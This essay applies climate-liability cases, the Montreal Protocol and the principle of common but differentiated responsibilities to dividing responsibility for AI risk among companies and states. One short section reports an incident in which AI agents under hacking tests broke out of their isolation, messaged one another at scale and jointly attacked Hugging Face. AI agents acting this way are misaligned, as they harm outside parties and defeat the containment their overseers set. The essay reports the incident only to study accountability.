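Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, feared that a lake below a melting glacier would flood his house. He asked the German energy company RWE to pay 0.47 per cent of the cost of protecting the house, the same as RWE's estimated share of the world's industrial emissions.

According to Noerr's *Lliuya v RWE*, a court in Essen dismissed Lliuya's claim against RWE in 2016 because the company was only one of many emitters. An appeal court in Hamm took a different view in May 2025, saying that a large polluter might have to take preventive measures. AFP (2025) reported that a polluter that refused could have to pay "in proportion to their share of the emissions". CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* explains that this kind of liability does not depend on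 fault.

Lliuya still lost because the judges found that he had not shown an imminent threat to his house. As Vieira de Castro notes, the risk of a flood was below 1 per cent. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* nevertheless calls the court's findings on liability groundbreaking. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) is more cautious because those findings do not bind other courts.

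The ruling is interesting for AI because it combines ideas that philosophers often keep apart. The duty is forward-looking, since the money would prevent a flood, but the court would set each polluter's payment by its past contribution. The court also rejected the defence that too many others had contributed. But a court could divide the cost of preventing an AI disaster in the same way only if it could work out how much each company had contributed to the risk.

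Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reported that only a small fraction of climate lawsuits had succeeded anywhere, and that none of those had led to liability damages. Mankin said the scientific case was closed but the future of the lawsuits was open, according to Axios' *New science on climate harms could boost litigation* (2025). Callahan thought a successful damages case against a fossil fuel producer was still years away, according to Atmos' *New study links 174 companies to deadly heat waves*.

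### Could investigators do the same for AI?

Responsibility would be easier to assign for some harms. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. In a sense, very many agents contributed to this harm, but one company was running all of them.

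Grey and Segerie write that responsibility for systemic risks becomes diffuse across many actors, so ordinary ways of holding people to account no longer work. That may be true of a gradual loss of human influence, but it is not true of the attack on Hugging Face, even if competition had made OpenAI less careful. Investigators could identify from the agents' messages which company should have contained them.

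Misuse is harder to trace. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to help write a program that shuts down a hospital. The chatbot's developer may have a record of the conversation, but investigators would also need to know whether the criminal could have written the program without help or with another company's chatbot. If he used an open-weight model on his own computer, there may be no record.

The effect of one company on the whole race is even harder to estimate. Callahan and Mankin can take Chevron's emissions out of their model because the laws of physics stay the same without them. To take OpenAI out of recent history, a researcher would have to guess when Google would have released its first chatbot, where OpenAI's engineers would have gone, and how much investors would have spent. Depending on those guesses, the researcher could find OpenAI responsible for most of the race or hardly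 any of it.

Better records would help with the easier cases. Carbon Majors exists because companies wrote down how much coal and oil they produced, often in reports to regulators. AI companies could keep copies of old models, logs of what their agents did, and a record of why they released each model when they did. If the records showed that managers had cut short a safety test because a rival was about to release something, we would learn more about blame from that than from any estimate of the company's share.

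But lawsuits are of limited use against a catastrophe. Climate damage builds up over decades, so a court can make a company pay for some of it while there is still time to prevent more. If an AI disaster killed a large part of humanity, there might be no court to hear the case and no company left to pay.

### "Someone worse would take our place"

An AI company that admits its work is dangerous may still say that stopping would not help, because a less careful rival would take its place. Fossil fuel companies use a similar defence, which lawyers call the market substitution argument.

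In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), a company wanted to open a coal mine near a small town in New South Wales. It argued that if the court refused permission, steelmakers would get their coal from a different mine and emissions would be no lower. The judge, Brian Preston, rejected this argument because the company had not shown that another mine would replace this one, and he did not think that the possibility of another mine could justify the damage this one would do. He refused permission, partly because of the emissions and partly because of the mine's effects on the landscape and the local community.

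He was right to ask for evidence, because economists would not normally expect full replacement. When one producer withdraws, the price rises. Other producers then sell more, but customers also buy less. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in price reduces demand by *d* per cent and increases other producers' supply by *s* per cent. For a small withdrawal, the share that nobody replaces is roughly:

*d* / (*d* + *s*)

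If *d* and *s* are equal, rivals replace half of the missing fuel. If *s* is three times *d*, they replace three-quarters. Erickson and Lazarus (2014) applied this kind of reasoning to the proposed Keystone XL oil pipeline. They estimated that each extra barrel produced would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels, with the other 0.4 replacing other producers' oil.

Callahan and Mankin's estimates of heat damage hold the global oil trade constant, so they don't account for rivals replacing a company's fuel. If rivals would have replaced 40 per cent of Chevron's fuel, the difference Chevron made to the damage would fall from $1.98 trillion to about $1.2 trillion. That is still a great deal of damage, so partial replacement is a poor excuse for a large producer.

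A Dutch case shows that the answer can differ between parts of one business. The environmental group Milieudefensie sued Shell, and in 2021 a court in The Hague ordered the company to cut its net emissions, including those from the fuel its customers burn, by 45 per cent by 2030, compared with 2019. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. The judges agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but found too little scientific agreement to set a percentage for one company.

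The judges also accepted a version of the substitution argument. Shell sells much more fuel than it produces, so it could have met the target by no longer reselling other companies' fuel, but other traders would have taken over that business. But the judges thought new oil and gas fields might conflict with Shell's duty. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

The difference between reselling and producing also matters for AI. A company that offers another company's open-weight model is easy to replace because a rival can download the same model right away, but a company that trains a model more capable than any other may have no replacement for months. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that the level of risk would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently, and this assumption is therefore least likely to hold for the leading developers.

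The AI company's defence goes further than Shell's, since it claims that its replacement would be worse. Whether this is a good reason to stay depends on how much of its work rivals would replace, how dangerous their version would be, and whether the company makes them go faster. Suppose its own work adds 10 units of risk, and its presence may also push rivals into adding 5 more:

| Share of its work that rivals would replace | Danger of their version, compared with the company's | Risk if it leaves | Is the risk lower if it stays and does not speed up rivals (10 units)? | Is the risk lower if it stays and speeds them up (15 units)? |
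|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | The same | 5 | No | No |
| 60 per cent | 1.5 times | 9 | No | No |
| 80 per cent | 1.5 times | 12 | Yes | No |
| 100 per cent | 1.5 times | 15 | Yes | No difference |
| 100 per cent | Twice | 20 | Yes | Yes |

A company can defend its work by pointing to a worse rival only if that rival would otherwise do most of the work, and is sufficiently worse to outweigh any effect the company has on the speed of the race.

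When there are only a few companies, one that stops can be harder or easier to replace. If it has skills that nobody else has, its rivals may take a long time to do the same work. But if its rivals are mainly short of chips, they can buy the chips it no longer needs and speed up almost at once.

A company could produce evidence about this by showing how quickly rivals matched its earlier models and letting outsiders compare its safeguards with those of its rivals. The pauses and delays of 2026 might also be informative. The defence would look stronger if customers and staff moved to less careful companies while a developer held back. It would look weaker if rivals also slowed down, or if their releases usually came soon after the company's own.

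Even a sound defence has limits. It can't work for the least careful company, because nobody worse could replace it. It may justify staying in business but not taking a particular shortcut, since a rival's carelessness is no reason for a company to skip its own safety test. It also doesn't remove complicity on Kutz's account. Companies and employees who stay should decide in advance what would make them leave.

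### Whom do experts hold responsible?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that most AI specialists would still hold developers responsible when many others contribute to a risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their minds. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. They considered 24 risks and scored the responsibility of seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

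Developers of general-purpose AI and those who govern it had median scores of 4 or 5 for most of the risks, while members of the public affected by AI usually had medians of 2 or 3. One expert compared developers to social media companies. People are responsible for the false stories they share, but the companies are in the best position to stop those stories from spreading.

Suppliers of computing power and data had comparatively low scores. These scores seem fair as a judgement about fault, but they may understate what the suppliers could do to help. The study is inconsistent about users, giving them moderate responsibility at most in its results but moderate to high responsibility for many risks in its discussion.

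The experts ranked competition between developers among the most severe risks. They estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that it would lead to a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. With practical and affordable precautions, the estimate fell to about 7 per cent. This was one of the largest falls for any risk, so the experts evidently did not think that competition was beyond anyone's control.

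Only 68 of the experts named competition as an area of expertise. People who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Nearly four-fifths came from Europe or North America. Specialists tend to give higher probabilities of disaster than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The experts had only a brief description of the precautions, so they may have imagined quite different policies.

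A bigger problem for assigning responsibility is that the study combined what an actor ought to do, what it is able to do and how much it contributes to the harm in a single score. A government might score 5 for its ability to stop the race, and a company might get the same score for taking part in it. The scores give both a reason to act, but they do not show that both are equally to blame.

### A closer comparison: the ozone layer

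Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) may be a better comparison for frontier AI than carbon dioxide. Manufacturers once used these gases in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Hundreds of millions of people used products containing CFCs, but only a few chemical companies made the gases. One of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply.

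CFC producers resisted regulation for years. In 1986 American producers supported international limits, partly because they feared their own government would otherwise restrict them while foreign rivals kept selling. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and in 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. AI companies that say they would slow down under common rules are in a similar position to those American producers.

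The treaty addressed the fear of replacement by limiting production in every member country and restricting trade with countries that stayed outside, so a company could not gain much by moving abroad. It also required each country to limit both its production and its consumption (defined as production plus imports minus exports), which avoided a choice between producers and consumers.

The Montreal Protocol has worked well. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. In 2022, scientists advising the United Nations expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

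AI would be harder to control than CFCs were. DuPont could develop other gases and sell them to the same customers. AI companies may have no equally profitable substitute for more capable models, although narrower systems could replace some of them. Many governments also see a lead in AI as a matter of national security, whereas they did not think CFCs would decide who won a war.

Cheating was also easier to detect. Scientists sampling the air noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned gas were rising again, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Nobody can detect a secret training run this way, although a very large data centre is difficult to hide.

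The methods of the Montreal Protocol might therefore suit AI chips better than AI models. A few companies make them, governments can count the chips, and members of an agreement could refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed outside. This would limit who could train the largest models, but it would do little about existing models, which people can copy without buying anything.

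## Can common but differentiated responsibilities be applied to AI?

The Montreal Protocol bound rich and poor countries on different terms. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting gases per person a year could wait ten years longer before phasing them out. Richer countries also paid into a fund that covered the extra cost of switching to other gases. The protocol is an early example of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), the principle that all states must act, but how much each must do depends on its contribution to the problem and its capacity to help. CBDR later became central to climate law, and it might also help divide the work of making AI safe, since a few countries are home to nearly all the leading developers.

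### From Rio to Paris

Governments set out CBDR in Principle 7 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. They agreed that states' responsibilities differ because states have contributed differently to environmental damage. Developed countries also acknowledged a responsibility based on their technology and money. The principle therefore based responsibility on both contribution and capacity from the start.

Under Article 3 of the UN climate convention, also from 1992, countries should protect the climate in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead. The convention put this into practice by setting extra duties for countries listed in its annexes. Every party had to publish an inventory of its emissions and draw up a programme for limiting climate change. Countries in Annex I, the developed countries and the former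 communist states of Europe, also had to adopt policies aimed at returning their emissions to 1990 levels. A smaller group of rich countries, in Annex II, had to provide money and technology to developing countries as well.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied this division by setting binding targets for 37 states and the European Union, which together had to bring their emissions to an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. It set no such targets for developing countries. A few months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that limited American emissions without limiting those of developing countries. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

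The lists also went out of date. China still had no target after it became the largest annual emitter in the 2000s. Singapore and Saudi Arabia had none either, although they were richer than some of the countries with targets. Governments agreed on a second round of targets for 2013 to 2020, but these did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the day the round ended.

The 2015 Paris Agreement dropped fixed lists of which countries must cut emissions. Every country must now submit a new plan of its own every five years. Developed countries should still lead and must still provide finance. The agreement repeats the CBDR principle but adds the words "in the light of different national circumstances", so a country's position can change as it develops.

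A fixed list of leading AI countries or companies would probably become outdated even faster than Kyoto's list did. xAI, founded in 2023, was one of the five developers that signed the White House accord three years later.

### What the International Court of Justice said

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states owe one another over climate change. The Court gave its advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. Such opinions carry great authority but do not bind states as a judgment would. According to the American Society of International Law, it was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's history of nearly 80 years.

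The judges said that CBDR "does not establish new obligations" but guides how courts should interpret treaties and customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. They described a spectrum of states rather than two groups, with the most developed at one end, the least developed at the other, and many in between that have grown richer since 1992. They also thought that the phrase about national circumstances left the core of the principle unchanged.

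The Court was less receptive to the polluter-pays principle. No climate treaty includes it, and states have not accepted that it applies directly between them. A state therefore can't demand payment from another state simply because the other has emitted more. It has to show that the other state broke an obligation.

The judges rejected some governments' argument that nobody could hold a particular state responsible for climate change because so many had contributed over so long a period. They said that scientists can work out each state's total contribution, and that the ordinary rules of state responsibility already cover harm with several causes. In an earlier case about the war in the Congo, the Court had recognised that it may have to divide responsibility for an injury among several parties. So an injured state can make a claim against any state that broke its obligations without suing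 all the others.

To get compensation, the injured state must still prove that climate change caused a particular event or trend, and then how much of the damage came from the other state's wrongful conduct. The judges accepted that this causal link is weaker than with local pollution, but they refused to presume it or to call it impossible to prove.

Two parts of the opinion's reasoning could be useful for AI. First, a claim does not fail just because there are many contributors. Second, a state can be responsible for failing to regulate the companies in its territory, even though it did not emit the gases itself. If a similar rule applied to AI, the American government could not excuse itself by saying that a private company had trained the dangerous model.

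However, the judges could rely on climate treaties and decades of emissions data. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, a summary of the opinion, explains that they also relied on a customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm. No comparable treaty obliges states to limit the risks of frontier AI, and it is unclear how far customary duties would cover an engineered disease or a failed power grid. There is also no agreed unit for measuring each state's share for AI.

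### Three reasons to ask more of some states

Philosophers have mostly discussed three grounds for dividing the costs of climate change. Blomfield, in *Who is responsible for the climate change problem?*, matches each to a principle:

- **Contribution:** Those who emitted too much should pay, in proportion to their excess emissions (the polluter pays principle).
- **Benefit:** Those who gained from activities that cause emissions should pay, in proportion to their gains (the beneficiary pays principle).
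- **Ability:** The wealthy should pay, in proportion to their wealth (the ability to pay principle).

The world could have emitted a certain amount without dangerous warming, so supporters of the polluter pays principle usually count only what a country emits beyond its fair share of that safe amount. By this standard, a farmer who burns wood to cook dinner is not a polluter.

**Excusable ignorance** is a common objection to charging past emitters, because it seems unfair to hold people to account for effects they could not reasonably have foreseen. *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice* (García-Portela, 2022) explains that many philosophers apply this excuse to emissions before 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. That would exempt 58 per cent of the carbon dioxide that people emitted between 1850 and 2019. One could still charge for these emissions under strict liability,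 which makes people pay for harm whether or not they were at fault, but the charge would then no longer rest on blame.

Ignorance is not always an excuse. In *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?*, Robichaud (2016) imagines several people who each build a house without energy-saving technology. Norm has never thought about the climate. Strat suspects that the climate might matter, but he avoids asking his neighbour, a climate scientist, because she might tell him to spend more. Robichaud finds that theories of responsibility conflict on such cases. Still, Strat's excuse looks very weak, since he is ignorant only because he chose not to find out.

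**Emitters now dead**, such as the people who ran British coal mines in 1880, cannot pay for today's damage, and it may seem unfair to charge people who were not yet born. The usual reply is that states outlive their citizens. Germany, for example, made its last payment on debts connected with First World War reparations in 2010, when hardly anyone who had fought in that war was still alive. The comparison helps only in part, because a government that signs for a debt knows it will have to repay it, whereas a government that allowed coal mining in 1880 did not know it would be asked to pay for the damage.

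The beneficiary pays principle seems to avoid both problems, because people alive today enjoy the wealth that earlier emissions helped to create. But people did not choose many of these benefits. A child born in Manchester can't refuse the roads and hospitals built with wealth from coal. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that you can't force a benefit on people and then demand payment for it. A supporter of the principle can answer that the money would go to the victims, not to whoever provided the benefit. Someone who inherits a stolen painting may have to return it, even though she did not ask for it and did nothing wrong.

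García-Portela doubts that the beneficiary pays principle escapes the objections to the polluter pays principle. Its supporters think beneficiaries should pay because the same emissions produced both the benefit and the harm. Before charging beneficiaries for a flood, supporters would therefore still have to show that emissions caused it, as they would before charging polluters. She also argues that the fairness concerns behind the ignorance objection apply to beneficiaries. For instance, a retired couple who have planned their old age around their savings may be as surprised by the bill as any polluter.

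Ability to pay avoids these historical disputes and is easy to measure, but it treats a rich country that cut its emissions early the same as an equally rich one that did nothing.

### Dividing a bill of 100

Suppose that three states have to share a cost of 100. State A industrialised long ago, B has grown rich recently, and C is still poor. They differ as follows:

| | State A | State B | State C |
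|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past emissions (per cent) | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Share of capacity to pay (per cent) | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Share of benefits (per cent) | 60 | 30 | 10 |

If the states divide the cost by contribution, A pays 80, B pays 15 and C pays 5. If they divide it by capacity, A pays 50, B pays 40 and C pays 10. If they divide it by benefit, A pays 60, B pays 30 and C pays 10.

Each ground also comes in several versions. Suppose that the states emitted 100 units between them, have equal populations, and could each have safely emitted 10. Then A exceeded its safe amount by 70 units, B by 5, and C not at all. Or suppose that half of A's emissions date from before anyone could have known about the harm, while all of B's and C's came later. The states might ignore the early emissions. Or they might charge emitters for the 60 later units and divide the cost of the other 40 according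 to capacity, much as some philosophers use ability to pay or benefit to cover costs that they can't assign to polluters.

| How the states divide the cost | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All emissions | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Only emissions above a fair share | 93 | 7 | 0 |
| Only emissions after the harm was known | 67 | 25 | 8 |
| Capacity | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Benefit | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Later emissions first, then capacity | 60 | 31 | 9 |

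B's bill is about six times as high under capacity as under fair shares. A pays least under capacity, while B and C pay least under fair shares, so each government can find a respectable principle that suits it. The last row would be a reasonable compromise because it holds A responsible for what it should have known and still covers the rest of the cost.

### How well do the grounds fit AI?

The historical objections are much weaker for AI. If the total computing power used for AI grew fourfold every year, three-quarters of all the computing power ever used for AI would date from the latest year, so most of the contribution would be very recent. Companies also can't easily claim ignorance, since the heads of several of them said publicly in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A company today might resemble Strat if it decided against a safety test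 because the result could delay a release.

The main contributors also still exist and can be held responsible for what they do. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and each is still led by the chief executive who ran it when it released its first chatbot. But companies don't last as reliably as states. One that caused great harm might go bankrupt long before anyone had paid for the damage, so it would be safer to collect the money in advance, perhaps through compulsory insurance or a levy.

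García-Portela notes that the difficulty of tracing a particular flood to emissions affects duties to compensate and to adapt, but not duties to cut emissions. We know that further emissions will probably do harm, even if we can't say where. For AI, most of the cost to be shared is for prevention, such as testing models and guarding them against theft. Governments could divide that cost without first proving that a particular company had caused a particular disaster.

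The lack of a unit remains a serious problem. A fair share is even harder to define, because nobody knows how much risk from AI would be safe, or whether any amount would be. Blomfield prefers to define excessive emissions as those that are avoidable and inexcusable, and this definition could work for AI. A company would then be contributing unjustly if it took a risk that reasonable precautions would have removed. Investigators could judge this case by case, but they would not get percentages like those in the table.

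It is also unclear which state a contribution belongs to. Suppose engineers in London design a model for an American company, which trains it in a data centre in the Gulf. Under the UN climate convention, governments report emissions that occur in their territory, and the same rule would assign this model to the country with the data centre. It would make more sense to assign it to the states that can control the company, probably the United States first and Britain second.

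Blomfield argues that climate change is dangerous partly because some communities are poor, badly governed or living on flood plains, so those who unjustly made people vulnerable have contributed to the problem even if they emitted nothing. Similarly, a government that leaves its hospitals with outdated software makes an AI-assisted attack more harmful, so it should bear some of the responsibility for protecting them. This does not reduce the responsibility of the model's developer, and it would be unfair to hold a government responsible in this way if it could not afford better software.

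Of the grounds for differentiating responsibility, ability is the easiest to carry over from climate change to AI, and Persson and Hedlund found that it matters whichever principle one starts from. But the ability to pay and the ability to act may belong to different states. The American government can pay for safety research and can also order OpenAI to delay a model. Norway is very rich and could pay for a great deal of research, but it has no frontier developer and can't order OpenAI to delay a model.

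Benefit is a better basis for assigning responsibility to companies than to countries. A developer chose to sell its models, so it can hardly object that it did not seek the revenue. But a country's benefits include those to people who did not choose them, such as a patient whose hospital starts to use AI, and who may not even know about them. Many developing countries also say that they have benefited too little from AI so far, so assigning responsibility by benefit would give them little of it.

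### Do diplomats use the principle?

Explicit appeals to CBDR seem to be rare in AI diplomacy. Related ideas are common, but most concern access to AI rather than responsibility for its dangers.

One of the clearest exceptions is a report for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, in which Zeng, Wang and colleagues complain that global AI governance does not reflect "the principle of differentiated responsibility". They want countries to share responsibility according to their level of development, technological capacity and the state of their institutions. Leading developers would be responsible for assessing and managing the risks of frontier models, while the people affected would have a right to supervise them. This is close to CBDR, but it is a recommendation by experts, not a commitment by any government.

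Chinese diplomats have put more weight on equality. Fortune (2024) reported that China proposed a UN resolution on AI because of the widening gap between the developed North and the developing South. *China stresses commitment to promoting AI governance* (Zhang, 2025) reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, defended the right of developing countries to develop and use AI "on an equal footing". This claim concerns countries' rights rather than their obligations.

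The Group of 77 (2026), which represents developing countries at the UN, made a similar case in a joint statement with China in January. The statement called for finance, training and technology transfer, particularly from developed to developing countries. Annex II countries owe these under the climate convention, but the statement does not mention CBDR or ask for lighter safety rules.

The statement was a contribution to the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to UN News (2026), governments held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. They did not set up the Dialogue to negotiate treaties, so it could not produce anything like the Kyoto targets. It may still help countries that have had little say in AI governance. Zeng and colleagues cite a count of participation in seven major AI governance initiatives, in which only seven countries had joined all seven and 118 had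 joined none.

China may have reason not to press the comparison with climate law. The climate convention treats it as a developing country, so it has no duty to pay for others. In AI it is one of the two leading powers, and any division of responsibility by contribution to the risk would give it one of the largest shares. The United States also has reason to avoid the comparison. The Senate rejected the approach behind Kyoto because it would have bound America but not China, and senators would probably object even more strongly to an AI treaty that did the same.

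### Rules that already differ by size

Governments already ask more of some AI developers than of others. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making it safe. They also accepted that countries might classify risks according to their "national circumstances", a phrase the Paris Agreement also uses. The declaration is voluntary and sets no penalties.

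The EU's binding AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with exceptions for some open models. If a company uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The company must then also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The company can try to show that its model is not dangerous despite its size.

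A law California passed in 2025 uses two thresholds. A company counts as a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure. Frontier developers must publish certain information about their new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

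California's two thresholds roughly match two of the grounds for differentiation. The amount of computing a developer uses is a rough guide to how much danger it might add, and its revenue is a guide to how much it can afford. Using both is sensible for reporting requirements, since a company with ten employees may struggle to produce long reports. But a new company with rich investors and no customers could train a very capable model and still have fewer duties than an established rival.

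Unlike climate law, these rules also distinguish between developers rather than between rich and poor countries. A Kenyan company that sold a very large model in Europe would have the same duties as an American one. This may be the better approach for AI, because duties depend on the model rather than the developer's nationality. It also adjusts as a country's companies grow, so governments need not renegotiate a list of countries.

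### When some states have more room

CBDR works for the climate partly because emissions add up, so other countries can make up for a poor country's emissions by cutting their own a little further. Under the climate convention, governments expected developing countries' share of emissions to grow because people there needed electricity, transport and industry.

The same allowance could be disastrous for dangerous AI, because some of its risks depend on the weakest safeguards. Zeng and colleagues warn that a gap in one country's regulation could put everyone at risk. They call this the "barrel effect", since a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows.

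An exemption would also attract business. Some factories move abroad to avoid limits on emissions, but a steelworks is expensive to move. A developer could copy a finished model to another country in hours. Training would be harder to move because it needs large data centres, but companies already rent these abroad.

The shipping industry has faced the same problem because a shipowner can register a vessel in almost any country. If a rule exempted ships registered in poor countries, many owners would move their registrations there. In 2011, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, adopted energy-efficiency standards for new ships regardless of where they were registered. Several developing countries, including China, objected that this ignored CBDR. The standards came with a promise of technical help, and governments could delay them for up to four years,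 but they did not exempt poor countries.

The comparison with climate law is misleading if it suggests that poor countries should have weaker protection against the worst dangers of AI. Exempting these countries from safety rules would do little to help them, because their own people would be among those at risk and their governments might be the least able to cope with a disaster.

### One standard, different bills

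A supporter of CBDR can reply that it has always concerned who pays as well as who may emit more. Countries could agree on one minimum safety standard for dangerous models and still divide the cost unequally.

Suppose countries A, B and C each have one developer, and meeting the standard costs 20 in each country, or 60 in total. If each country pays for itself, C pays as much as A. If they split the total according to capacity, A pays 30, B pays 24 and C pays 6. C's developer still has to pass the same tests as the others, but the other countries pay 14 of its 20. Rich countries would have a selfish reason to accept this, because a gap in C's safeguards would endanger them too.

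In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) similarly propose minimum worldwide requirements for what developers document and disclose, and a common framework for testing frontier models. They also suggest regional centres, shared access to computing power, data in many languages and a voluntary fund. Zeng and colleagues go further on funding and suggest reducing a country's debts if it meets agreed goals for building its AI skills.

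Voluntary funds are a weak point. In 2009, rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but according to the OECD they did not reach that amount until 2022. The UN gave the Global Dialogue no new money from its regular budget. Poor countries would be taking a risk if they accepted the standard at once and relied on a promise of help later. It would be fairer to make the duty to test a model and the provision of the means to test it conditional on each other.

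Sharing technology is also less straightforward for AI than for climate change. A rich country that gives a poor one the designs for a better solar panel helps to reduce emissions, but one that gives away a very capable AI model may spread the danger that the safety standard was meant to contain. Governments could avoid some of that danger by paying for access to a model that stays on its developer's computers. A health ministry in Malawi could then use the model with all its safeguards in place, but the developer or its government could cut off the service at any time, which would leave Malawi in an unequal position. Help with smaller models, testing skills and computing power for local needs would make Malawi less dependent and carry much less risk.

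Some countries may suspect that a common standard is meant to keep them out. Zeng and colleagues point out that developed countries often set the standards, which raises the cost of taking part for those that come later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons while the others give them up in return for help with nuclear energy. India has always refused to join because it regards this bargain as unequal. An AI standard would invite the same complaint if it restricted newcomers but not today's leading companies.

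A strict standard for frontier models would cost most poor countries little at present, unlike giving up coal, because they have no company close to training such a model. The standard could exempt small, harmless systems, so a start-up in Nairobi that helps farmers identify crop diseases would not need to hire safety testers. For models that could help kill a great many people, the rules should depend on what the model can do, regardless of where its developer is or how little that developer earns, while income can determine who pays for the tests.
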